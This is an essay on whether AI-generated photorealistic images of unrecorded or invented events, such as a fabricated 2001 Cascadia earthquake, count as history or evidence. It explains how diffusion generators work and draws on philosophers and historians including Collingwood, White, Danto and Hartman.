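# Generated images of events that never happened: whether they are history, and who their author is

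## How software makes pictures of events nobody recorded

An image generator is a program that turns a prompt, usually a written description, into a picture, called an output. It relies on patterns in a very large stock of existing pictures and on a seed, a set of random starting numbers that makes two runs of the same prompt come out differently. By 2023 the best outputs could pass for photographs, and people were using generators to show past events that no camera had recorded and events that never happened.

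In March 2023, a slideshow called "The 2001 Great Cascadia 9.1 Earthquake & Tsunami" appeared on the Reddit forum for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. It showed a disaster on the West Coast of North America, followed by press conferences and the clean-up. No such disaster occurred, as Xiang (2023) reported for Vice in *People Are Creating Records of Fake Historical Events Using AI*. Other posts showed an invented "Blue Plague" in the Soviet Union of the 1970s and an invented solar storm that knocked out American power in July 2012. The solar-storm series had captions in date order and included pictures of Barack Obama speaking at the White House and green auroras over the Palace of Westminster. Its maker, who posts as Arctic_Chilean, openly presented it as a "what-if" event based on a real solar eruption on 23 July 2012.

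### Three earthquakes

Two real earthquakes in the same region help to say what is odd about the invented one.

On 28 February 2001 a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck near Nisqually, Washington. The Washington Geological Survey's *2001 Nisqually Earthquake* (2026) reproduces a seismogram from a Seattle station on which the shaking starts at 10:54:47 a.m., turns violent eight seconds later and tapers off by 10:55:45. The US Geological Survey collected 10,723 reports through a web survey about what people felt. Photographs show the broken brickwork of the Cadillac Hotel in Seattle and a landslide across a highway near Olympia. The earthquake is a recorded event because it happened and accounts and pictures of it survive.

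On 26 January 1700 the Cascadia fault, which runs offshore from Vancouver Island to northern California, broke along much of its 1,000-kilometre length, causing an earthquake of about magnitude 9. The earliest written records from the Pacific Northwest date from nearly a century later. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *1700 Cascadia Subduction Zone Earthquake* describes how researchers established what had happened from Japanese tsunami records, drowned trees and Indigenous oral histories. An unrecorded event is one that happened but has no surviving account or picture. The 1700 earthquake fits this definition imperfectly, because the oral histories are accounts. The eighteen earlier great earthquakes that geologists count on the same fault over the past 10,000 years presumably fit it better. For the purpose of making pictures, though, the 1700 earthquake counts as unrecorded, because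 no image shows how the Pachena Bay people's winter village on Vancouver Island looked on the night the tsunami destroyed it.

A recorded event also contains many smaller events that nobody recorded. A seismogram of an earthquake and ten thousand survey answers about it leave out what fell off the shelves in most of the kitchens around Puget Sound.

The earthquake in the slideshow is an invented event, meaning one that never happened. It combines the year of the Nisqually earthquake with the fault that ruptured in 1700, and its magnitude of 9.1 is within the range of 8.7 to 9.2 that researchers give for the 1700 earthquake. The event is plausible, but there are no facts about it for a picture to get right or wrong. The question of how many reporters attended the press conference after the Great Cascadia earthquake of 2001 has no true answer, whereas the question of how many houses stood at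 Pachena Bay in January 1700 does, even if nobody will ever learn it.

A generator runs in the same way whichever of the three earthquakes the user names, and the pictures can look equally convincing.

### From static to photograph

Midjourney and many other generators work by diffusion. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains the method for lawyers and points out that companies and users make choices at every stage. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes one such generator in enough detail to show where those choices stop.

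Lens began by learning from about 800 million captioned pictures, some public and some private, including some that were already synthetic. People chose the sources and the automatic filters, which removed pictures that were pornographic, watermarked, or too small, blurred or dark, as well as any that scored below 3 on a program that rates beauty. Nobody chose the pictures one by one, since looking through them at one per second would take a person 25 years. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the captions, which average 109 words, following an instruction that the team had drafted.

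Next comes training. The software takes a picture $x_0$, draws some random static $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

The picture is clean at $\sigma = 0$ and pure static at $\sigma = 1$. (Here $x$ is a compressed version of the picture, which a separate component later expands into pixels.) A neural network receives the mixture, the value of $\sigma$ and the caption, and has to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the static. Whenever the prediction is off, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the error. Engineers choose the design of the network, the size of the adjustments and when to stop. Lens has 3.8 billion parameters, and nobody set any of them by hand. After this phase, the Lens team trained the network further on about 8,000 prompts, with written criteria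 that rewarded good composition and physical plausibility, so the result reflects human taste about pictures in general.

Then a user types a prompt. A text encoder, which in Lens is a language model, converts the words into numbers $c$, which the network uses as it used the captions in training. The software also generates new static from the seed. Many users never see the seed, and those who set it, say to 42, still can't predict what picture it will produce.

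The network now runs in reverse. Starting from pure static, the software repeats a small step, which Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, write as

$$x_{\sigma'} = x_\sigma + (\sigma' - \sigma)\,v(x_\sigma, \sigma, c)$$

where $v$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma'$ is a slightly lower noise level than $\sigma$. It helps to imagine that only one training picture had ever carried a given caption. The prediction would then be exactly $\epsilon - x_0$, and a single step from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 0$ would turn the static back into that picture. In reality thousands of pictures fit a caption such as "flooded street after an earthquake", and the prediction with the smallest average error points toward the mean of them all, which is a blur. A short step toward the blur leaves a mixture that sits a little closer to some possible pictures than to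 others. The next prediction averages over that narrower set, and so on until one sharp picture is left. (A network that minimised its error perfectly would only ever hand back its training pictures. Real networks miss that target and blend what they have absorbed, which is roughly why most outputs are new.) Lens takes 20 steps by default, and an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about three seconds on one processor.

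Chance enters this procedure once, in the static. The same model, prompt, seed and settings produce the same picture. Whether a church tower appears behind the flooded street therefore depends on the seed and the model's parameters together, and unless the prompt mentioned the tower, nobody chose to include it or leave it out. The system's designers chose the number of steps and the rule for taking them, but nobody guides the picture from one step to the next.

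Human choice matters again once the software has produced an image. The user can discard it, change the prompt, run it again many times, and then crop, caption and arrange the images worth keeping. Much of what made the solar-storm series persuasive was work of this sort. The software also limits the user's options. Arctic_Chilean thought Midjourney had captured the look of early-2010s news footage very well, but could not get it to produce a city without power, which the series needed because it depicted a blackout.

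### When a language model plans the picture

That is how the software worked in 2023. In most current products, a second program between the user and the generator adds details that used to be determined by the user or the seed.

The simplest method is to rewrite the user's prompt. OpenAI's 2026 developer documentation states that a language model automatically revises each prompt before the company's image tool runs. In its example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the request had left open, and adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming. When Abdulrahman and colleagues gave their base generator the prompt "a cherry tree in winter", it produced spring blossoms. After a language model expanded the prompt with bare branches, a light covering of snow and possibly a pale grey sky,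 the blossoms disappeared. Across five sets of prompts whose content the software had to infer, rewriting raised the share of requirements that the image met from 37.7% to 50.8%. The Lens team, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its default rewriter, calls the practice standard.

A rewriter may spell out what the user already meant, or it may add content of its own. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on another generator, describes its rewriter as a translator of the user's intent, not an enhancer of content. That is a reasonable aim, and the winter tree arguably meets it, since anyone who asks for a cherry tree in winter probably wants it bare. But the same report mentions users who ask the software to "add a title" without saying what it should be, and these users have no wording in mind for the rewriter to translate.

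OpenAI lets developers read the revised prompt. Abdulrahman and colleagues propose a method that would leave no revised prompt to read. They retrain the text encoder so that the plain prompt has much the same effect as a rewritten one. On prompts that require inference, the method recovers 41% of the rewriter's benefit. A system built this way would add the snow to the cherry tree without the word "snow" appearing in any text a user could read.

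Some systems plan images as well as rewriting prompts. Google's guide to its current image models, *Nano Banana image generation*, explains that they go through a reasoning stage that developers cannot switch off, which can include up to two trial images to test the composition. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that searches the web and produces several images from a single prompt. In 2023 the maker of a disaster slideshow presumably had to think up the press conference and the clean-up one prompt at a time, but a planner can now supply that sequence. *Generation Navigator* (2026) presents a closed-loop system that chooses the next step after an image is generated, taking over some of the rejecting and retrying that a user would otherwise do.

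Together, these pieces can produce images with nobody overseeing the work. Google accepts large sets of prompts as batch jobs and returns the images within 24 hours. A program can write the prompts, submit them and file the results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says that another model checks each output for policy breaches before the user sees it. The same document warns that, without safeguards, the new model's realism could make fakes of real people, places or events more convincing. OpenAI's users generate too many images for the company to have people inspect them all. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) puts the number at more than 3 billion a week, or about 5,000 a second. Most of these probably have at least one viewer, the person who asked for them. But the process doesn't require a viewer, so a picture of a ruined town can exist although nobody described that town,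 looked at the picture or decided to keep it.

### AARON and "Eno"

Software was making pictures with unplanned details long before diffusion models. The painter Harold Cohen conceived AARON, a drawing program, in the late 1960s and developed it for decades, writing its if-then rules himself. The Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* gives the example of a rule to start in the foreground of a drawing and move toward the back, which AARON combined with random events. AARON had no stored plants to copy, and according to the museum it grew each one from rules about size, levels of branching and leaf pattern. Cohen could not have predicted a particular leaf any better than a Midjourney user can predict a particular brick, but he could have pointed to the rule that produced the leaf and explained why he wrote it. Nobody can do that for the brick, because the model produced it from a few billion numbers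 set by training.

For the documentary "Eno" (2024), Gary Hustwit's portrait of the musician Brian Eno, Hustwit and his editors cut the individual scenes, and a program called Brain One selects which of them to show, and in what order, before each screening. Hyperallergic's *You Can't Finish This Brian Eno Doc in a Single Lifetime* explains that the opening and the ending never change, that some scenes can only follow certain others, and that some cannot appear in the same screening. Criterion Channel's *Eno* counts 52 quintillion possible versions and specifies that the software is "non-AI". Hustwit can have watched only a tiny fraction of them. The software may juxtapose two remarks in a misleading way in a version that nobody has watched, but every shot of an interview in every version comes from a conversation that took place in front of a camera.

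A diffusion generator can make a picture of an earthquake with a collapsed overpass that no one wrote a rule for and no camera recorded. The picture may still be indistinguishable from a photograph, and its look may come from thousands of real ones.

This leaves two questions. The first is whether a person who produces such a picture, whether of the earthquake of 1700 or of the one in 2001 that never happened, makes history in any sense of the word. The second is who the author is when an algorithm makes the work. People were asking this about computer art well before diffusion models. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings, 2019) puts it first in its list of questions.

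## What "history" means, and whether a generated scene can be an instance of it

The word "history" covers both the past and what people say about it, so the phrase "creating history" is ambiguous. It can mean any of these:

1. bringing past events about, as Julius Caesar did when he crossed the Rubicon into Italy in 49 BCE;
2. giving an account of the past, as historians do;
3. producing records of the past, as a seismometer does during an earthquake;
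4. changing what people believe about the past;
5. making an object that later historians will study.

Nobody making pictures in 2023 could cause an earthquake in 2001. The person behind the Cascadia slideshow caused a Reddit thread and some press coverage, but those events happened in 2023.

A seismogram is a record of an earthquake because the ground's movement produced its line. Nothing in the slideshow depends in that way on what the fault did in 2001, so the slideshow is not a record of an earthquake, although its pictures look like records and Vice called such pictures "records" in a headline. The slideshow does preserve evidence of what Midjourney's software could do in March 2023.

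A more serious reason to count a generated scene as history is that it can change beliefs about the past. *The Rise of Artificial History* (Forman and Neikrie, 2024) uses the term "artificial history" for the ability of generative AI to produce believable but wholly fictional pasts. Before the 2022 invasion, Russian state media told Russians without evidence that Ukraine needed "denazifying", and Forman and Neikrie ask what would happen if a web of generated eyewitness accounts supported such a claim. The accounts might well persuade people, but it would be odd to call the result history. The Piltdown skull, an older hoax that they mention, misled anthropologists for about four decades, and its exposure changed beliefs about human ancestry but not the ancestry itself.

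Almost anything, even a shopping list, can become an object of later study, so qualifying as one does little to set the slideshow apart. A historian in 2100 could use it to find out what disasters people liked to imagine in 2023, much as historians use forged charters to learn what the forgers wanted. Similar research has already started at Uppsala University, where *Synthetic Pasts*, a project running from 2026 to 2028, trains open image and text models on nineteenth- and twentieth-century material to study what notion of history they embody.

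That leaves the sense in which historians create history, by giving an account of what happened.

### Caesar's journey to Gaul

Historians routinely describe things that no source mentions, which is the best reason to think a generated scene might be history too. The Oxford philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood defended the practice in a 1935 essay in *The Idea of History*. He was arguing against what he took to be the common-sense view, that a historian finds a witness and believes what the witness remembers. On that view, a historian who adds anything to the sources is tampering with them.

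Collingwood's counterexample is Caesar's journey from Rome to Gaul. The sources place Caesar in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later day, but don't describe the journey. Historians add it "with a perfectly good conscience". This is imagination, but the evidence requires it, just as someone who sees a ship, looks away for five minutes and then sees it further along has to imagine it at the points between. If historians also supplied the names of the people Caesar met and what he said to them, they would be going beyond what the evidence requires and doing the work of a historical novelist.

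This line is too strict if taken literally. Evidence rarely rules out all but one conclusion, and even for the size of the 1700 earthquake, researchers have only a range. A looser version keeps the point of the example by saying that a detail belongs in a history to the extent that the evidence supports it.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for the winter village at Pachena Bay on the night of 26 January 1700. The evidence supports a village, a tsunami and the village's destruction. Everything else in the image, such as the number of houses, the carving on a post or a woman looking out to sea, has the same standing as Caesar's conversations on the road. A historian writing prose can leave out what the evidence doesn't support, and can write "the wave destroyed the village" without saying how many houses it had. A photorealistic view of the village in moonlight has to show some number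 of houses.

Museum illustrators have the same difficulty, and they deal with it by leaving areas vague or by explaining in a caption which parts are guesses. Someone using a generator can do this too. So a generated scene of an unrecorded event can belong to a historical account, provided somebody separates what the evidence supports from what was invented to fill the scene. The image doesn't show the difference, because the software renders the well-supported wave and the invented woman equally sharply.

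Collingwood also compared histories with good novels. Both are works of imagination, and both must be coherent. He thought they differ because "the historian's picture is meant to be true", so historians must follow three rules that novelists can ignore.

Historians must locate their picture of the past in a specific place and time. The Cascadia slideshow does this, since its title gives a year and its setting is a real coast. Collingwood thought that imaginary worlds should avoid real places, and he praised the novelist who turned Oxford into Christminster. Makers of invented disasters instead use the most recognisable people and places, such as Barack Obama or the Palace of Westminster.

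The picture must also be consistent with the rest of history. Two novels can contradict each other, but there is only one historical world, so everything in it has to fit together. The slideshow cannot fit, because a magnitude 9.1 rupture in 2001 would have appeared on seismometers around the world. The instruments in Seattle that recorded the much smaller Nisqually earthquake would almost certainly have recorded it too.

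Collingwood thought the relation to evidence was most important. By evidence he meant something the historian can perceive now, such as a written page, a building or a fingerprint. No such evidence supports the earthquake in the slideshow. Collingwood's objection to the philosopher F. H. Bradley also applies to the defence that a rupture in 2001 was at least plausible because the fault has broken many times before. Bradley had proposed that historians should judge testimony by asking whether events of the reported kind do in fact happen. Collingwood objected that this is a test of what could have happened, and that a historical novel passes it as easily as a history.

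Generators are very good at passing Bradley's test because training teaches them what collapsed overpasses generally look like, but this is no evidence that a particular overpass fell. Collingwood also objected that human customs change so much that present experience is a poor guide to the past. For example, the Greeks and Romans exposed newborn children to limit their population, a practice unlike anything the scholars who wrote about them had experienced. A model trained mostly on recent photographs is likely to get a village of 1700 wrong for much the same reason.

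Collingwood required a historian's picture of the past to be coherent and also to fit the present. He denied that historians have any fixed facts to start from, because they must judge every source before using it. He rejected Suetonius's statement that Nero planned to evacuate Britain, although no better authority contradicts it, because it did not fit the picture of Nero's policy he had built from Tacitus. This seems to help the defender, because if a historian can reject a Roman biographer's statement for not fitting a picture, perhaps any sufficiently coherent picture counts as history. But Collingwood wrote that a historian tries to reconstruct the past of *this* present, the one we can see around us. The coast of Washington today is not what a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in 2001 would have left behind, so a picture of that earthquake fails his requirement even if it is coherent.

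### "All history is constructed narrative"

A bolder defence of generated scenes does without evidence altogether. It runs roughly like this:

1. Every history is a narrative that a historian has constructed.
2. The events do not supply the shape of the narrative. The historian imposes it, for aesthetic or political reasons.
3. So what makes a narrative history is its construction, and not its agreement with events.
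4. A captioned series of generated scenes is a constructed narrative about the past.
5. So a captioned series of generated scenes is history.

The claim about imposed shape comes from Hayden White, the American theorist of history. In *Metahistory* (1973) he distinguished three kinds of strategy that historians use to give their narratives the effect of an explanation. One is emplotment, arranging events as a romance, a comedy, a tragedy or a satire. Levisohn (2002), in *Stories about Stories about History*, quotes White's view that the best grounds for preferring one perspective on history to another are "ultimately aesthetical or moral rather than epistemological". White later called historical narratives "verbal fictions", with contents "as much invented as found".

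The Cascadia slideshow has a plot. An earthquake followed by press conferences and a clean-up makes a story of recovery. If the maker had put the flooded towns last, the same pictures would have been closer to a tragedy. The user, or a program that plans the sequence, can choose between these plots as freely as any historian White described.

The argument still fails at the third step. Even if all histories are constructed narratives, some constructed narratives, such as novels, are not histories. White did not draw the conclusion either. He held that historians, unlike novelists, are restricted to events that have a specific place and time and that someone could in principle have observed. He also accepted that a historical work can properly be tested by whether its factual statements are true. As Levisohn explains, White's theory treats single statements as true or false, but the plot imposed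 on them as neither. The statement "An earthquake of magnitude 9.1 struck the Pacific Northwest in 2001" is therefore false whatever plot someone builds on it.

(One could quibble that the invented earthquake does have a place and a date, and that people would have observed it if it had happened. White's talk of observable events is loose enough to let this through. His requirement of true statements is not.)

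White's distinction does support the weaker claim that users are free to choose how they tell the story of a real event, though it doesn't justify adding an invented one. Two people could illustrate the real Nisqually earthquake with generated scenes, one telling of a historic hotel in ruins and the other of a city that escaped with little damage. On White's view, the facts would give no grounds for choosing one story over the other.

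A defender could challenge the distinction between fact and narrative, as Levisohn does. Someone watching the bombardment of Fort Sumter in 1861 might have reported moving cannonballs, injured men or the beginning of the American Civil War, and it isn't obvious which of these is the plain fact. Even "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" is a small story with a beginning and an end. If facts are themselves small narratives, White may have had no sound basis for excluding fiction.

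Levisohn draws the opposite lesson. White admitted that a historian who told the life of President Kennedy as a comedy would "misfire". This makes sense only if facts such as the assassination, together with beliefs such as that an early and violent death is a misfortune, can count against a plot. If facts and stories are less separate than White thought, facts can discredit stories more easily, which weakens the case for counting the slideshow as history. The Fort Sumter example doesn't help that case either. The rival descriptions all describe something that happened in Charleston Harbor, but nothing happened off the coast of Washington in 2001 that "the Great Cascadia Earthquake" could describe.

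The defender can still say that there are no facts outside our descriptions. This would put the slideshow on a level with the seismogram, but only by making every story about the past count as history. There would then be little point in calling generated scenes history.

Levisohn argues that historians do not make up plots from nothing. They start with narratives borrowed from earlier books and popular culture, and work out new ones by comparing and adjusting these. On his account, they ask whether a borrowed narrative is true of the village or war in question, and revise it if it isn't. A generator also makes new things out of what others have made, but the diffusion procedure has no step at which this checking and revision could happen.

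### What a perfect record would leave out

A thought experiment by the American philosopher Arthur Danto suggests that even perfectly accurate generated scenes would fall short as history. Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what goes on in people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper, disputes much of what other philosophers have made of the example but accepts its starting point, that this complete chronicle would still be inadequate as history.

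The reason is that the chronicler does not know the future. In 1618 the chronicler could record that some men in Prague had thrown others out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody yet knew the war would last thirty years. The chronicler would record Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth. Danto called descriptions of an event that refer to later events "narrative sentences", and he argued that historians cannot do their work without them.

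Suppose that a generator, by extraordinary luck, produced an accurate picture of every moment of the night of the 1700 earthquake. The pictures would form a chronicle, but they would not show that this was the fault's last great rupture for at least three centuries, or that researchers would later date it with the help of records from Japan. Somebody would have to add these facts afterwards, most likely in words. Even at its best, then, the photographic realism that generators excel at would supply only the part of history that Danto's chronicler already has.

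Danto's example also shows the only way people can add to the past. When Newton published his physics, it became true that a great scientist had been born some decades earlier. In the same way, the slideshow made it true that the Nisqually earthquake struck in a year someone would later choose for an imaginary disaster. This adds a new description of a real earthquake but does not create a second one.

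*What did Danto show?* argues that none of this is special to history. A biologist who watches a population split cannot know whether a new species is forming until many generations later. Sometimes observers lack the concept they need. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and noticed none of the marks that glaciers had left all around them. Astronomers took photographs that included black holes before anyone had the concept of one. The paper concludes that Danto's point has little practical importance, which may be right, but the astronomy example shows a difference between photographs and generated images. An astronomer's photograph can contain more about its subject than the astronomer understood, because light from the sky made it. A generated image also contains many details its maker never planned, but no future concept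 will turn the brickwork in the Cascadia slideshow into a discovery about 2001.

### What would have happened

Historians sometimes write about events that never took place, such as when they ask what would have followed if nobody had been thrown out of the window in Prague. *What did Danto show?* treats answers to such questions as by-products of explanation, since someone who knows what caused a war can say something about what would have happened without that cause. Evidence can support the sentence "if this had happened, that would have followed" even though its first half is false.

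The invented solar storm of July 2012 is a fair example. The real eruption behind it missed the Earth, but physicists and engineers can bring evidence on whether a hit would have knocked out power in the United States. Some of the pictures illustrate an answer. The auroras far from the poles are an expected effect of such a hit, and Obama is shown at the White House because he was president, but there is no basis for inferring who would have sat in the front row at his speech. One can also read the Cascadia slideshow as an illustration of what a magnitude 9.1 earthquake would have done to the region in 2001. Read that way, it contains no false statement about the past, but it needs support from engineering and geology, which its maker might or might not be able to give.

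Weinstock (2025), in *Memory, Ghosts and Trauma*, treats photorealistic images of this kind as a separate genre from deepfakes because their makers do not set out to deceive. She starts from the philosopher David Lewis's remark that things could have been different in countless ways. To her, image generators seem well suited to showing pasts that could have been, because each output is one of endlessly many pictures that the same prompt could have produced.

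Running a prompt again with a new seed is different from asking a counterfactual question about history. A historian asking such a question keeps most of the world fixed, changes one thing and uses knowledge of causes to follow the consequences. A new seed produces a different picture of the same supposition. It may add a church tower to the street or remove it, but it doesn't establish what else would have been different if the eruption had hit.

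Much of what people post online is closer to the alternate-history novel. Forman and Neikrie describe a YouTube channel called Epentibi, with close to 30,000 subscribers, whose owner makes newsreels for the world of a video game in which Nazi Germany won the Second World War. Some use the voice of Walter Cronkite, the American newsreader. The TikTok account @what.if_ai, which has more than 88,000 followers, shows worlds in which the colonisers were colonised. Its creator, Jerald Marin, hopes to contribute to a conversation about the legacy of colonialism.

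None of this is forgery as it stands. A forger passes an object off as having an origin it does not have, so whether something is a forgery depends on its actual origin and the origin claimed for it, not on whether its content is true. A fake eyewitness sketch of Pachena Bay would be a forgery even if it showed every house in the right place. A Cronkite bulletin about a Nazi victory is not a forgery as long as Epentibi presents it as fan work, but anyone who posts an unaltered thirty-second clip of it as archive footage has made one.

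### Two girls on the *Recovery*

In counterfactual history the writer knows what happened and imagines something else. The American scholar Saidiya Hartman instead writes about people who left almost no trace in the archive. *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) returns to two enslaved girls who died aboard the slave ship *Recovery*. In 1792 a jury acquitted its captain, John Kimber, of murdering them. The ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had flogged one girl severely for several days. The other, whom the crew called Venus, appears in a few lines of cross-examination. Hartman points out that we have no autobiographical account by any woman who survived the Atlantic crossing as a captive.

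She calls her method critical fabulation. She rearranges the elements of the recorded story and retells them from contested points of view to imagine what might have happened or what someone might have said. In the essay she pictures the two girls as friends, one cradling the other as she dies, and then withdraws the scene. She admits she had wanted to console herself, and the tenderness was at odds with the violence of the ship. The method requires "narrative restraint, the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure", and she decides to leave the girls as she found them.

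By Collingwood's standard the friendship is an invention, like Caesar's conversations on the road. Hartman does not say otherwise, and she describes her method as imagining "what cannot be verified". But she rejects Collingwood's view that a truth nobody can justify by evidence is of no interest to a historian. Captains, surgeons and lawyers produced the evidence about the *Recovery*, and Hartman wonders whether, by keeping to it, she was only upholding the rules of the historians' guild and sealing the girls' fate. This is a good objection to indifference about what the archive omits, but it does not turn the imagined friendship into knowledge. The essay stays honest because the reader sees her make the scene up and then take it back.

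A photorealistic image cannot by itself show that its scene only might have happened. A generator given a prompt about two girls in the hold of a slave ship will produce faces, expressions and light from a hatch. Hartman stresses that the archive gives no glimpse of the girl's face, and the generated face would be a blend of other people's. A user could recover some of Hartman's restraint by showing a dozen outputs from different seeds side by side, so that viewers would not take any one of them as the actual scene. The display would still include two dozen faces, though Hartman provided none.

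Several of the artists Weinstock discusses fill the gaps in the archive. In 2024, Claudia Larcher and Susana Pilar Delahante Matienzo made works with imagined photographs that show women as leading figures in the politics, art and philosophy of the mid-twentieth century, and people of colour as respected members of American society before the Civil War. These works are not forgeries, because they are openly art about exclusion. Weinstock sees both the promise and the danger of AI photorealism in such projects. The danger is real, because a viewer who doesn't know their purpose may think the exclusion was milder than it was.

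She also mentions the Spanish agency Domestic Data Streamers, which turns refugees' spoken memories into images that look like photographs. This is closer to what Collingwood had in mind, because the picture starts from testimony and the person whose memory it shows can correct it, for instance by saying that a stove was on the other wall.

Roland Meyer, who teaches digital cultures in Zurich, sees a problem with repairing an archive in this way. DIZH's *Synthetic archives*, a summary of his argument from a research programme of the Zurich universities, explains that Western commercial imagery dominates the pictures used to train generators, and that these pictures have gaps of their own. An artist who fills a gap in the record with a generator may therefore be filling it partly with something like advertising. Meyer is also concerned that real archives are shrinking while synthetic ones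 grow. Deletion campaigns in the United States have removed thousands of images of women, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour from digital collections. He also discusses "Afterlives" (2025), a documentary by Kevin B. Lee, in connection with images of Islamic State's crimes, which are now almost impossible to find online but survive in distorted form in AI training data. A generated substitute would not make up for such losses, because a historian can investigate who took a real photograph and what else was in the room.

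### Robert Capa's missing film

The photographer Robert Capa landed in Normandy with Allied troops on 6 June 1944. According to Digital Camera World, he shot four rolls of film that day, and only 11 images survived an alleged mishap at the developing lab. In *We Are at War*, the conceptual artist Phillip Toledano used AI to generate a version of one of the lost rolls, a contact sheet of 36 frames that begins in a pub and moves through the battle to the dead and wounded. He included out-of-focus and badly aimed shots because a real roll would have had some. The work takes the form of a 1944 newspaper, with generated articles and advertisements, and comes in a period-style box. Toledano exhibited it at a photography festival in Deauville, on the Normandy coast.

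The series mixes recorded, unrecorded and invented things. D-Day is about as well recorded as any battle, so the landing is no invention. There is no record of what Capa photographed in the missing frames. The mishap is only "alleged", so those frames may never have existed, in which case the contact sheet replaces photographs that were never there. The faces in the pub are invented. As an account of the landing, the series adds nothing a historian could use, since any detail not already known from elsewhere came from Toledano's prompts or from the software.

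Toledano says he wants to "demonstrate how utterly convincing invented history can be", and he does not offer the contact sheet as an account of the landing. He adds that if we can rewrite the past so persuasively, we should imagine what we can do with the present. The contact sheet is decent evidence for his claim, which is about photographs and the people who trust them.

Only Toledano's disclosure of what he did separates *We Are at War* from a forgery. A competent forger would also have thought of the missed shots, the newspaper and the box. His disclaimer is outside the frame, so it would be lost if someone took a single picture from the contact sheet and posted it alone. Hartman's disclaimer is part of her text, and anyone who quotes the imagined embrace at any length has to quote some of the doubt too. The Digital Camera World article raises the question of why audiences accept invention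 in films about real events but feel uneasy about it in photographs. Part of the answer is presumably that nobody watching a film about D-Day takes the actors for the men who landed, whereas a photograph normally shows someone who was there.

### A new name, and a machine historian

The Spanish historian Alberto Venegas Ramos avoids the question of whether such images are history by giving them their own category. *Usos y abusos del pasado sintético* (Venegas Ramos, 2026) defines the "synthetic past" as a way of reconstructing the past through digital technologies, social media and cultural products, and distinguishes it from both the historical past and the mediated past. It examines the synthetic past's use as spectacle, as an ideological tool and as a space of resistance. These uses match the cases well. The Cascadia slideshow is mostly spectacle, Forman and Neikrie's imagined Russian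 campaign would be ideological, and Larcher and Delahante Matienzo are attempting resistance.

The label "synthetic pasts" helps separate generated scenes from historians' work, but it covers very different things. "Reconstructing" suits a careful picture of Pachena Bay, where there was something to reconstruct, but not a picture of an earthquake that never happened. Calling both "synthetic pasts" leaves open whether each event took place and what evidence supports the details.

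Others have asked whether software could do the historian's job. Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, had ChatGPT summarise testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995, and published his analysis in the journal *Rethinking History* in 2025. The publisher's account is on Scimex, under the title *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*. ChatGPT omitted a survivor named Luisa D.'s account of how her mother cut her own finger to give her drops of blood to drink when she was seven and dying. Burzlaff concludes that such systems summarise without interpreting and smooth over contradictions that historians ought to preserve, and adds that if a machine can do a piece of historical writing, "it was never historical enough".

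No result could count against that last claim, because it disqualifies anything a machine writes on the ground that a machine wrote it. The omission is better evidence, but it concerns one chatbot in 2025, and to show that the fault lies with machines one would need to compare summaries of the same length by people. Still, Burzlaff's observation matters for pictures too. He says that AI relies on "pattern, frequency, and proximity", and one would not predict from patterns that a mother would give her child blood to drink. It is as unlike ordinary experience as the Roman exposure of infants was for Collingwood's colleagues. If an illustrator asked for a scene of a mother caring for a sick child during the Holocaust, the generator would be most unlikely to add the cut finger unprompted, and the illustrator would have to know the testimony to ask for it.

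The American Historical Association's *Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) expresses confidence in the value of human-authored interpretations of history. One can share that confidence and still think that software could in principle produce history. Archives now offer assistants that answer questions about the past using an index of their documents. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, argue that these tools, and the way companies market them, cause serious conceptual confusion. But these assistants at least retrieve sources, while a diffusion model on its own does not.

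Image systems are moving in the same direction. One that searches the web before it draws could find the evidence about Pachena Bay, include a winter village and leave out the brick houses. Its picture would be based partly on the drowned trees and the oral histories, and so come closer to satisfying Collingwood's rule about evidence than most hand-prompted pictures. But Collingwood thought that a historian who accepts or rejects a source becomes responsible for the resulting statement and can't pass that responsibility back to the source. A user who publishes the picture as a view of Pachena Bay in 1700 takes on the same responsibility, including for houses that the software added and the user never checked.

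## Whether a generated image can be evidence about the past

A photograph of the Cadillac Hotel in Seattle after the 2001 Nisqually earthquake is good evidence that the earthquake broke its brickwork, because light from the broken wall made the picture. The photograph is a trace, something that an event caused and left behind. Seismograms are also traces, as is a layer of sand that a wave carried inland. A painting of the hotel would also depend on the wall, but only through what the painter noticed and believed. A painter who thought the cornice had survived would paint it whole, while a camera would record the damage even if the photographer never saw it.

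In 1984 the American philosopher Kendall Walton concluded from this difference that when we look at old family photographs "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves" (quoted in Cohen and Meskin, *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*). He called photographs transparent and grouped them with mirrors, telescopes and microscopes. If your great-grandmother had smiled, her photograph would show a smile, whatever the photographer believed. Ordinary sight depends on its objects in the same way.

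The main objection, from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll, is that someone who sees a cup can tell roughly where it is, but someone looking at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln can't tell where Lincoln is in relation to them. Walton replied with the example of a carnation seen through a long series of mirrors. The viewer has no idea which direction the flower is in, yet surely sees it. Cohen and Meskin accept that reply and revise the objection. They argue that seeing something requires a process that carries information about its location, even if the viewer forms no belief about it. Mirrors generally provide this information but photographs don't, since if you walk across a room with a picture of your grandmother, her direction from you changes and the picture stays the same.

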